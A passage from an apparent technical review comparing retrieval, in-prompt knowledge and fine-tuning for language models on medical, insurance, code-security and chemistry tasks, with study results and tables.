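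| | No retrieval | Single search | Multi-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46 | 53 | 62 |
| MedGemma 4B | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65 | 66 | 76 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71 | 75 | 81 |

With a single search, the 4B models repeat Buskila's pattern, in which passages help the general model a little and the medical one not at all. With the multi-step search, the ranking changes, and the general model with retrieval scores higher than the medical model without it at both sizes. The margins are only six and five questions, however, and none of these four models improved significantly individually after Wind and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Their evidence for the method is the average score of all 25 models they tested, which rose from 67 to 75 per cent. Mistral Large extracted the key concepts from each question and GPT-4o-mini wrote up the evidence, so part of Gemma's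 gain may come from knowledge or reasoning in these larger models.

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from simpler retrieval on exam questions across a wider range of model sizes. They gave five general models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, passages from PubMed abstracts, textbooks and two collections of questions and answers from the public. The three smaller models scored lower on average with every source than without retrieval. Mistral 7B, for instance, dropped from 75.7 per cent to between 68.6 and 72.3. The largest gain for either big model was half a point. The absolute scores are surprisingly high. Llama 3.1 8B got 83.8 per cent on the licensing questions without retrieval, whereas Med42 got 55.5 in the study by Sultana and colleagues. Comparisons within each study are therefore safer than comparisons between them.

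### Is the answer in the collection?

Retrieval had its largest advantage in tests designed so that the collection almost certainly contained the answer. GPT-4 wrote Ovadia's current-events questions from the passages that the search later returned, and Soudani's ideal search returned the page about the person in the question. The medical exams were not tied to the collections in this way.

Results within single studies show the same pattern. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found the clearest gain on open-ended BioASQ questions, which experts based on PubMed literature, when the search also covered PubMed. Llama 3.1 8B's word-overlap score rose from 21.7 to 27.4, whereas most changes on the other open-ended sets were below one point. In the radiology study, a radiologist judged the retrieved evidence relevant for only 48 of the 104 questions. Multi-step retrieval raised average accuracy on those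 48 by 13 points, from 68 to 81 per cent, compared with eight points over the whole set.

Models sometimes answer incorrectly even when the prompt contains enough evidence. Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research for which another language model judged that every search method had found sufficient evidence. Adding passages from a keyword search raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 41 to 66 per cent but lowered Qwen 2.5 72B's from 38 to 35 per cent. The two models are about the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Irrelevant passages, which real searches often return, can lower accuracy further.

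### How new are the facts?

Medical licensing exams mostly test established knowledge, which appears many times in the pretraining data of general models and even more often in the training data of medical models, so a search adds less. In the radiology study, o3 and GPT-5, which were among the strongest models of 2025, did slightly worse with a single search than without retrieval. o3 fell from 86 to 85 per cent and GPT-5 from 82 to 80 per cent.

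A model's original weights contain little that helps it answer questions about events after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three seven-billion-parameter models on events in 2024, all of which happened after the models were trained. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the test's more than 10,000 four-option questions. Mistral scored 27.6 per cent alone, 32.0 per cent after continued pretraining on articles about the events and 65.4 per cent with retrieval. This agrees with Ovadia's result.

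Supervised fine-tuning did better than either, at 81.3 per cent. Yang and colleagues trained the model on questions written by DeepSeek and tested it on questions GPT-4 wrote from the same articles. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned model chose its answers through an extra output layer trained for that purpose, while the other set-ups picked the most probable letter. Questions written by language models may also give away the right option through patterns in its length or level of detail. A test on events missing from the training questions would show how much of the 81.3 per cent was due to knowledge.

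In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) avoided the multiple-choice problem by asking for free-form answers, which a language model graded. They trained Llama 2 7B on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and asked 468 questions about them. Training on the articles alone helped modestly. Adding many rewritten versions of each article, including simplified versions, dense versions and lists of questions and answers, brought the model's score close to the one it got with the best-matching article in the prompt.

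Retrieval in this study was much less accurate when the search returned five 512-token chunks instead of one whole article. Training on rewritten articles, without any question-and-answer lists, was almost as accurate as retrieval with chunks. GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the main set of rewritings, which may have made the training questions resemble the test questions. Even so, the study is good evidence that training can teach a model new facts if the developer prepares the text well, as the experiments on invented facts also suggest.

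### How much reasoning does the question need?

A question about Lisa Miller's birthplace can be answered by finding the right sentence, but a licensing question usually describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step, so the model has to work out which facts matter before it can use them. Buskila suggests this as one reason the passages did not help.

The same difficulty arises in the search, as an example from Sultana and colleagues shows. The question is about a seven-year-old boy whose asthma gets worse in spring, and asks which mediator an experiment describes. The model's rewritten search query includes "IL-4 IgE class switching", so it had already narrowed the problem to a mechanism, and perhaps to the answer, before looking anything up. A model that can't narrow the problem this way will search for the wrong thing.

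Sultana and colleagues also had Med42 reason step by step, which raised its score from 55.5 to 59.7 per cent, nearly as much as the best retrieval set-up. Adding retrieval as well brought the score to 60.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.68). Reasoning and retrieval may recover many of the same facts, since reasoning helps a model recall what its weights already store. Reasoning took over thirty times as long as answering directly, so retrieval was the faster way to get a similar improvement.

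Retrieval can help even when a question requires reasoning. The 2024 questions by Yang and colleagues required the model to combine several facts, and retrieval more than doubled the scores of all three models because the facts were not already in their weights.

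## Which route predicts better on specialised cases?

Predicting a case means using the facts about one patient, contract or molecule to infer a diagnosis, an amount or a measurement. Developers can put written knowledge, such as a guideline, in the model's prompt, or fine-tune the model on labelled cases, such as past patients and their diagnoses. In studies from 2024 to 2026, prompt knowledge mostly did best when a written rule settled the answer, and fine-tuning when there were hundreds or thousands of labelled cases similar to the new ones. Few studies tested both routes on the same cases, so much of the evidence for this pattern is indirect.

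### Clinical decisions

The broadest evidence comes from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies, selected from 1,890 search results, that adapted language models to diagnosis, triage and similar tasks. Of these, 17 used retrieval, 7 used fine-tuning and 11 used hybrid systems that combined several methods.

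Retrieval helped most when the question matched an authoritative document. In one study, access to the European Society of Cardiology's 2020 guideline on acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies) raised the accuracy of DeepSeek R1 from 78.9 to 94.7 per cent and that of ChatGPT-4o from 71.1 to 92.1 per cent. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 38, so the test may have had only 38 questions, in which case the gains were six and eight questions. In another study, a curated reading list raised a trauma radiology chatbot's score for grading injuries from 48 to 87 per cent.

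Fine-tuning did well on narrow classification tasks. Researchers often score these by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B scored 0.912 at detecting cancer from fragments of DNA in the blood, on data from a source not used in its training. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on records of 274,348 people, scored 0.892 for major depression and beat conventional machine-learning models. GPT-3, fine-tuned on records of only 350 visits to rural clinics, came close to paediatricians at diagnosis (87.3 against 91.3 per cent, a gap that chance could explain).

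Patel and colleagues found that hybrid systems did best on complex tasks, but they used "hybrid" loosely. One hybrid, for stroke, combined LoRA with structured emergency notes and calls to other software tools. Another, for liver cancer, combined guideline retrieval with image analysis and a step-by-step prompt. The hybrids' success therefore doesn't show that combining fine-tuning with retrieval works better than using either alone.

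The review also includes conflicting results on whether retrieval helps reasoning models. Patel and colleagues concluded from a radiation oncology study that models such as DeepSeek R1 gain little or nothing from it, but DeepSeek R1 gained almost 16 points in the cardiology study. The type of question or the quality of the document probably matters as much as the type of model.

The evidence behind the overall pattern is weak. Using a standard checklist for prediction studies, Patel and colleagues judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias, 9 at unclear risk and 1 at low risk. Many studies did not test the model on data from another source or check whether its stated probabilities matched how often it was right. Twenty-two were computer benchmarks, and only four followed cases prospectively. The tasks, models and measures differed so much that the reviewers could not pool the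 results into an average.

The three groups of studies were also not compared directly. Researchers tended to use retrieval for guideline questions and fine-tuning for classification, so the review doesn't show how well retrieval would classify DNA fragments or how well a fine-tuned model would apply the cardiology guideline. The review's pattern by task is plausible, but it partly reflects which method researchers chose for each task. Buskila, by contrast, tested every set-up on the same questions.

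### Rare diseases

Researchers have tested some rare-disease diagnosis systems on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, pooled 15 studies with 39,529 cases. On average, the models listed the right disease first 43.3 per cent of the time.

Systems that used retrieval, fine-tuning or agents that work in several steps reached 52.5 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent for models with an ordinary prompt. The first figure combines all three methods, so it can't show which route is better. The choice of test made a bigger difference, with averages of 52.0 per cent on the RareBench collection and 21.7 per cent on the Phenopacket Store, where about half of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. Nguyen and colleagues rated every result as being at high risk of bias, mostly because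 the models might have seen the test cases in training.

One of the 15 studies compares the routes directly. *Multimodal integrated knowledge transfer to large language models through preference optimization* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a fine-tuning method called MINT and applied it to Llama 3.2 3B, a small general model. The data covered 6,522 patients with about 528 diseases. A separate model, which sees facial photographs as well as text, ranked the possible diseases for each patient. The ten diseases it ranked most likely, with the true diagnosis moved to the top, became the preferred answer, and the ten it ranked least likely became the rejected answer. Training then made Llama, which sees only text, more likely to produce the preferred list and less likely to produce the rejected one.

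For the retrieval route, the researchers supplied the original Llama model with passages from two curated knowledge bases on genetic diseases and their symptoms. They tested every version on 5,980 synthetic clinical notes based on structured patient records. The table gives the percentage of notes for which each version ranked the right disease first.

| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | 72 diseases in the training set (1,638 notes) | 396 diseases outside it (4,342 notes) |
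|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Original with retrieval | 26.5 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| MINT | 47.6 | 7.0 |

MINT was by far the best on diseases it had trained on and the worst on the others. The original model did better on the other diseases than on the ones MINT trained on, so they were not inherently harder, and fine-tuning made the model worse at them. Wang and colleagues found that 377 of these 396 diseases never appeared in the preferred or rejected lists, so training gave the model almost no information about them and pushed it towards the diseases in the lists.

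Training on the 6,522 patients taught the model which of some 500 disease names go with which symptoms, but not a general method of diagnosis that would also work for a disease it had no patients for. A reference entry describes the disease itself, so it can help even if the model has never trained on a patient who has it. However, retrieval improved on the original model by only 2.5 points for the unfamiliar diseases and still put the wrong disease first in about six cases out of seven.

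MINT learned from patients and retrieval used reference works, so the two methods differ in their material as well as their route. A model trained on the reference works might do better on unfamiliar diseases than MINT did, and a prompt full of solved cases might do no better than MINT. The gap between 7.0 and 13.8 per cent may therefore have more to do with the material than with whether it was in the prompt or the weights.

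The table also shows how the mix of patients decides which route wins. Let p be the share of patients whose disease was in the training set. The expected accuracy of each route is then

MINT: 47.56p + 7.00(1 − p)

retrieval: 26.45p + 13.80(1 − p)

If p is the share of patients with a disease from the training set, the two routes perform equally well when 21.11p = 6.80(1 − p), which gives p = 0.24. MINT is therefore the better choice when more than about a quarter of patients have such a disease. In this test 27 per cent did, so the routes score almost the same when weighted by the number of notes, at 18.1 per cent for MINT and 17.3 for retrieval. The paper's own combined figures are a little further apart, at 20.2 and 17.6 per cent. MINT would have looked far better on a test set with more patients who had common diseases, and worse than retrieval on one with more patients who had unusual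 diseases.

### Insurance calculations

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, under contracts that set out how the two companies share premiums and losses. *Utilizing large language models (LLMs) for quantitative reasoning-intensive tasks* (Hao, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can work out these shares. The 100 questions came from training materials at the reinsurer Swiss Re and covered 25 types of calculation, such as how much the reinsurer pays after a loss of a given size. People marked each answer from 0 to 1, for a maximum total of 100.

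They compared three ways of preparing Llama 2 chat models:

- One worked example in the prompt, with its reasoning steps.
- Fine-tuning with LoRA on up to 1,150 calculation questions with worked answers.
- Fine-tuning on domain text, in the form of 1,200 questions and answers that explain reinsurance concepts. Half were rewordings by a language model.

Without examples or fine-tuning, the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 13.8, 17.2 and 19.9. The worked example raised the largest model to 46.7 but helped the smaller ones much less. After fine-tuning on all the calculations, the 7B model scored 76.6 and the 13B model 83.1. The researchers lacked the computing power to fine-tune the 70B model. GPT-4, also without examples or fine-tuning, scored 63.9.

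Training on domain text alone did not help, and it made the 13B model worse. The models tended to describe the problem instead of calculating an answer. When the researchers added a worked example to the prompt, the 13B model trained on domain text performed about as well as the 70B model. The experiments with invented facts suggest a reason, because the models in them could not use facts they had learned until they had practised the right kind of question.

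Domain text, which explains concepts, helped most when calculation questions were scarce. With only 200 calculation questions, the 13B model scored about the same as it did without training, and adding the domain text raised its score to 60.7. The 7B model needed about 600 calculation questions to reach its best score, but only 400 when it also trained on the domain text. Its best score was the same either way, so the domain text had no detectable benefit in the marking once a model had enough calculation questions.

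The study is a limited comparison of the two routes. The training and test questions covered the same 25 types, so the high scores show that the models learned familiar kinds of calculation, much as MINT learned familiar diseases. Testing them on a type of contract missing from the training set would show whether they had learned more. The example in the prompt was always of the same type as the question, which Hao and colleagues acknowledge favours the prompt route. They did not test retrieval or put the rules themselves in the prompt. The models date from 2023, and a current model would probably start from a much higher score, leaving less for fine-tuning to add.

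### The same labelled cases in the prompt or in training

Trad and Chehab (2025) come closer to a fair comparison in *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, because they used labelled cases and the same model for both routes. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash pieces of code with known flaws and asked which of four types of flaw each piece contained. A piece could contain more than one type.

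For the prompt route, a search program found the pieces of training code most similar to the one being checked and put them in the prompt with their labels. For the weight route, the researchers fine-tuned Gemini on 2,000 labelled pieces of code. They also fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small older model that Microsoft researchers had pretrained on code. The scores below are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model finds).

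| Set-up | F1 (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Gemini, no examples | 36.4 |
| Gemini, 10 random examples | 65.7 |
| Gemini, 10 similar examples | 71.4 |
| Gemini, 20 similar examples | 74.1 |
| Gemini, fine-tuned | 59.3 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 91.2 |

With two similar examples in the prompt, Gemini scored 61.5, already slightly better than after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples. But the comparison somewhat favours the prompt route. The search for similar examples could draw on the whole training set, while Google's service limited fine-tuning to 2,000 examples. The researchers also used the service's default settings and did not give the fine-tuned Gemini any examples in the prompt. The task was easier than real security work, because every piece of code contained at least one of the four flaws.

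CodeBERT beat every version of Gemini by a wide margin. When the possible answers are few and fixed, a small model that outputs labels directly can work better than a large general model adapted by prompting or fine-tuning. Patel and colleagues reported a similar result in cardiology. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 20 labelled heart tracings, detected a weak heartbeat with 79.9 per cent accuracy, while a dedicated image network reached 89.1 per cent.

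### The number of labelled cases

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how many labelled cases they had. Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with current models in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*. They gave GPT-6 Astra 60 molecules labelled with a property in its prompt and asked it to predict that property for 40 others. For comparison, they used the same 60 molecules to adapt eleven models pretrained on molecular structures, either by changing the weights or by training a small predictor on top of the frozen model.

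They scored the numerical predictions with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value for molecule i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average true value. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always guesses the average scores 0. GPT-6 Astra beat the best chemical model on five of the six tasks. For example, it scored 0.97 against 0.63 at predicting the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water. It did worse at predicting whether a molecule blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, a kind of biochemical task that the chemical models' training data suit well.

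The researchers then varied the amount of data for one property, the energy of a molecule's lowest empty electron orbital.

| Labelled molecules | GPT-6 Astra, examples in the prompt (R²) | Best chemical model (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 100 | not tested | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | not tested | 0.97 |

The chemical models needed well over ten times as many labels to match GPT-6 Astra's results with 60. With 100 labels, changing their weights worked worse than leaving them frozen and training only the small predictor. With 10,000, fine-tuning with LoRA worked best. Training can't reliably improve millions of weights from a few dozen cases, but it can use detail from thousands of cases that a prompt has little room for. Ostarkov and colleagues add that as the prompt fills with cases, the reasoning gets longer and eventually exceeds the model's output limit.

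This comparison isn't a clean test of the two routes because it uses different models for each. GPT-6 Astra had also learned a lot of chemistry in pretraining. When the researchers shuffled the labels in the prompt, making the examples wrong, the general models still did surprisingly well. They may have remembered the answers to these public tests, or ignored the false examples and reasoned from the molecule's structure. In either case, part of their accuracy came from the weights. The chemical models were also weak. A much older method, which describes each molecule with 43 calculated numbers, scored 0.86 on the water task when paired with a modern predictor, compared with 0.63 for the chemical models.

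In the medical and insurance studies, accuracy also depended on the amount of training data. When Wang and colleagues trained MINT on a fifth of its training patients, its top ten diagnoses included the right disease for 19.3 per cent of test patients. The figure rose to 34.6 per cent with two-fifths of the training patients and 53.0 per cent with all of them. The number of cases at which fine-tuning starts to predict better than prompting varies by task. The reinsurance models improved sharply at around 400 to 600 examples across 25 types of question, while a task with hundreds of possible diagnoses needs thousands, because each diagnosis needs some cases of its own.

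### Labels that change over time

A labelled case is useful only while its label remains correct. Experts can change the recommended treatment for a heart attack, but not whether a blood sample came from a cancer patient. In the Mayo Clinic review, fine-tuning's best results are mostly on stable labels such as cancer or depression, and retrieval's are mostly on guidelines that experts revise. This difference may partly explain why the better route varies by task.

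Correcting a model fine-tuned on Indian bail decisions from before July 2024 requires new decisions under the one-third rule, and few of those exist just after the law changes. If the law is in the prompt, a developer can replace the old section with the new one the same day. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, a 2026 study of software vulnerability detection, gives the same reason for using retrieval, since developers can add newly discovered flaws to the knowledge base without retraining the model.

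Solved cases in a prompt go out of date just as training cases do, so a search might still return bail orders decided under the old rule. The developer can delete those orders from the collection, but removing their influence from the weights requires more training. The studies here did not measure how much accuracy each route loses after a rule change. A test would run both systems on cases from before and after the change and record how much new data each one needed to recover its accuracy.

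### Cases from another site

Most studies test a model on cases from the same source as its training data, which favours fine-tuning. The stroke system in the Mayo Clinic review correctly separated strokes from other conditions in 99.0 per cent of cases from the source of its training data, but in 95.5 and 79.1 per cent of cases in two outside groups of patients.

Such a drop can occur because hospitals write notes differently, see different mixtures of patients and may use different standards for the same diagnosis. A fine-tuned model can learn these local patterns along with the medicine. The effect varies by task, even within one system. The stroke model stayed above 97 per cent accuracy on the outside patients when it had to decide whether a stroke came from a blockage or a bleed. The DNA-based cancer model also kept a high score on outside data, perhaps because it relied on laboratory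 measurements rather than a doctor's wording.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar drop for RareSeek, a 70B model fine-tuned for rare diseases. It put the right disease first in 68.4 per cent of cases from the hospital records used in its development and in 39.2 per cent of cases from RareBench. The two sets contain different diseases, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the drop. Most plain and fine-tuned models scored between 19 and 24 per cent on the Phenopacket Store, while RareSeek reached 41.4 per cent with retrieval from a graph that links diseases to symptoms.

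How much retrieval helps also depends on where the cases come from. In the MINT study, it raised the original model's top-ten accuracy only from 5.2 to 6.5 per cent on patients from the training database, whose records are mostly short lists of symptom terms. It raised accuracy from 5.1 to 30.1 per cent on the clinical notes, written as prose, about diseases from the same training set. Both tests used the same knowledge base, so the form of the records or the particular diseases must have affected how well the search worked.

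## When does knowledge in the prompt help, and when does it do harm?

Putting medical text in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 26 points on questions about rare cases, but lowered the newer GPT-5.4's by five points on published diagnostic puzzles. Text in a prompt helps when it contains something the model needs and cannot recall. When it doesn't, the model may copy irrelevant material or leave out facts it would otherwise have included. The result depends on the search, the collection searched, the amount of text and how much the model already knows.

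### An expert evaluation of medical retrieval

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), a group led by the Yale School of Medicine, have traced these failures in the most detail. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, they had 18 medical experts judge every step between the search and the finished answer.

Half of the 200 test questions came from patients on an online consultation service, and the other half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered all of them with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. The retrieval set-up followed common practice in 35 published studies. A program searched PubMed, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia using each question as written, and added the 16 best matches to the prompt.

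The experts judged passages and answers using must-have statements, single facts that an adequate answer has to include. There were 1,924 of them, nearly ten per question. Physicians had already marked them for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o picked them out of expert explanations for the exam questions.

Nine medical students checked each of the 16 passages against each must-have statement for its question, making 30,784 judgements. They then checked which passages the answers cited. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether each claim in an answer was true and whether the answer covered the must-have statements. They did not know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. The two groups made 80,482 annotations in total.

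### How evidence gets lost between search and answer

The largest loss occurred in the search. Only 21.8 per cent of the top 16 passages, about three and a half per question, supported any must-have statement, and for 31 per cent of the questions none did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7 per cent of the must-have statements.

Coverage was much better for patients' questions (53.6 per cent) than for exam questions (27.8 per cent). For an exam question, the passage that decides between two diagnoses may have little in common with the patient's symptoms, so a search by similarity can miss it. Similarity can also mislead in simpler ways. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama's answer included some of this material.

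The models then chose poorly among the passages they received. The table gives percentages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited retrieved passages that were relevant | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| Relevant retrieved passages that the model cited | 48.5 | 27.4 |
| Must-have statements covered by the cited passages | 30.6 | 22.1 |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1 | 34.5 |

Kim and colleagues looked up a sample of the references that matched no retrieved passage. They could not confirm the existence of 77.2 per cent of Llama's references and 13.3 per cent of GPT-4o's. A list of citations under a medical answer is therefore weak evidence that the literature supports the answer.

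Retrieval made the finished answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers in which every claim was true fell from 68 to 62 per cent, and Llama's fell from 39.5 to 38.5. Completeness also fell, most clearly for Llama, whose coverage of must-have statements dropped by 5.3 points. The size of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy is uncertain because it was 12 answers out of 200 and the experts agreed only moderately about which claims were true.

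However, errors were more common when search or selection failed. Llama's claims were true 94.0 per cent of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.3 per cent when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o the figures were 97.1 and 95.2 per cent. In one answer, GPT-4o named 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

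When the search found support for a must-have statement and Llama cited it, retrieval raised Llama's coverage of such statements from 51.9 to 57.1 per cent. When the search found no support, coverage fell from 46.7 to 39.4 per cent. Llama had included some of these facts when it had no passages, but left them out when the prompt contained passages about something else. Part of this pattern may come from how the comparison was made, since an answer that cites a passage is more likely to repeat what the passage contains.

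### A repair and its limits

To improve the search, Kim and colleagues then had the model first answer without passages and used that answer, including its step-by-step reasoning, as the search query. To improve selection, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the experts' relevance labels for 3,200 question-passage pairs and used it to filter out irrelevant passages. If the filter rejected every passage, the answering model received none.

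They tested this on 2,374 new questions from five public medical benchmarks. The table gives the nine models' accuracy in per cent, ordered by accuracy without retrieval.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
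| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models. The repaired version was more accurate than ordinary retrieval for all nine, but its gain over no retrieval mostly shrank as the models got stronger, and the two strongest did best with no passages. GPT-5.4 lost 2.6 points with ordinary retrieval, which was almost certainly not chance, and one point with the repaired version, which could be (p = 0.12). On the two Llama models, the better query helped more than the filter. For the 8B model, the query alone added 4.8 points, the filter alone 3.9 and both together 6.6.

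The same happened with 1,278 published cases from the JAMA medical journals, where the model has to give a diagnosis or the next step in a patient's care. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 85.4 to 80.4 per cent with ordinary retrieval and rose to 84.4 per cent after the repair. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 55.1 to 54.8 per cent with ordinary retrieval and rose to 60.1 per cent after the repair.

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what the relevant passages contain, but that irrelevant passages can still mislead them. They point out that these tests contain few questions about new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, which are the main reasons to use retrieval in medicine. The lack of gain from retrieval therefore applies to established knowledge.

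After the repair, 36.3 per cent of the passages that Llama cited in a sample of the JAMA cases were still irrelevant. Searching with the model's own reasoning can also carry a mistake into the search. In one child's case, the model's first answer pointed to a parvovirus infection, so the search focused on that and found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

With the repair in place, only the full mixture of sources helped with every kind of question. Textbooks, guidelines and a clinical reference work, without the research articles, lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases, as did Wikipedia alone. Authoritative texts alone may have been too narrow for these cases, which journals publish because they are unusual.

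### Questions that guidelines do not answer

Retrieval did far better on a test made entirely of unusual cases. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 639 questions written from published case reports of patients whose illness or treatment fell outside the standard guidelines. Each question gives the patient's history up to the unusual step and asks what to do next, and the model answers in its own words. The reports came out after 2022 and had at most three citations, so their findings are unlikely to have appeared often in a model's pretraining data.

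GPT-5.2 drafted the questions and answers from the reports. Claude Opus 4 then changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses, so that a question would not just repeat its source. Eight physicians rated the results, and the researchers kept only questions rated 4 or 5 out of 5. For retrieval, a program searched 53,617 case reports, including the questions' sources. In a separate condition, the researchers supplied the source report directly to show what an ideal search would achieve. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the best search program they tried.

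| Model | No retrieval | One retrieved report | Five retrieved reports | Source report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 82.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.1 | 63.4 | 59.8 | 78.7 |

An ideal search would have raised GPT-5.2's score by 33.8 points. Retrieving one report raised it by 20.8 points, which was 13 points less because of search errors. Retrieving five reports narrowed the gap to 7.6 points.

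The size of the loss is close to what one would expect if a wrong report were simply useless. The search put the source report first for 64.3 per cent of the questions. Suppose the model then does as well as it does with the source report, and otherwise does as well as it does alone. GPT-5.2's expected accuracy is

0.643 × 89.8 + 0.357 × 56.0 = 77.7 per cent

and its actual accuracy was 76.8. The same calculation comes within two points of the actual figure for the other four models in the table. On this test, then, a wrong report did little harm on average, and the cost of a miss was the lost benefit. Each ten points of search accuracy were worth about 3.4 points to GPT-5.2. The estimate assumes that the questions the search missed were no harder than the others.

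Small technical choices changed search accuracy by more than that. When the program kept only the first 512 tokens of each report and question, it ranked the source report first for 35.2 per cent of questions instead of 64.3 per cent. By the same calculation, this truncation would lower GPT-5.2's score by nearly ten points.

Even with the source report in its prompt, GPT-5.2 got about one question in ten wrong. For GPT-5.2 and three other leading general models, more than 40 per cent of such errors came from answering a different question, for instance by listing treatments beyond the step that the report described. MedGemma more often failed to extract the answer from the report. The marking was strict, and Lee and colleagues accept that some questions may have more than one reasonable answer, so not all of these errors would matter to a doctor.

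The absolute scores warrant some caution because GPT-5.2 drafted the questions, graded the answers and scored highest, although physicians agreed with 93 of 100 of its gradings. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because the same grader marked every model in every condition. The test assumes that the collection contains a report on nearly the same problem, which a doctor with an unusual patient cannot count on.

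### Expert background for predicting experiments

When a model retrieves its knowledge, its results depend on both the value of that knowledge and the quality of the search. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) removed the search by having experts write the background for each question. In its 405 tasks, models predict the outcomes of real physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The models had no web search, so they could not look up the results.

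One task in *SciPredict* describes tests of two capuchin monkey species on puzzle boxes and asks which species is more tolerant of others and better at solving problems. The expert background includes that brown capuchins let other monkeys stay close while feeding. This doesn't reveal the result, but it makes some of the answers less likely.

Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got 14 to 26 per cent of the tasks right, and human experts got about 20 per cent. The expert background raised every model's accuracy by 1.2 to 5.8 points, about three on average. The average gain is only about 12 of the 405 tasks, but a gain in all fifteen models is unlikely to be chance.

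Sehwag and colleagues also tested whether the background worked by supplying missing facts. They turned each background statement into a question and removed the statement if the model could already answer the question. This removed more than 70 per cent of the statements for every model. Most models did better with the full background than with only the facts they lacked. Restating known facts therefore helps, perhaps by showing which of them are relevant to the problem.

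Models could not do this selection themselves. When they wrote their own background before predicting, most did worse than with no background. Adding their statements to the experts' rarely helped. In the Yale study, by contrast, a model's own reasoning was useful as a search query. A query based on a wrong guess may still retrieve a useful passage, but a wrong statement in the background directly affects the prediction.

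### Facts taken from another model's reasoning

Background written by a stronger model can work much better. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (first posted in August 2025), Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 work through science questions. They extracted the general facts it had used, without the steps or the answer, and put these facts, which they call knowledge ingredients, in the prompts of smaller models.

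The smaller models were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in its original form and after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. The table gives percentage accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Facts from its own reasoning | Facts from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 34.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, reasoning-tuned | 40.8 | 54.5 |
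| Llama, original | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama, reasoning-tuned | 39.4 | 54.7 |

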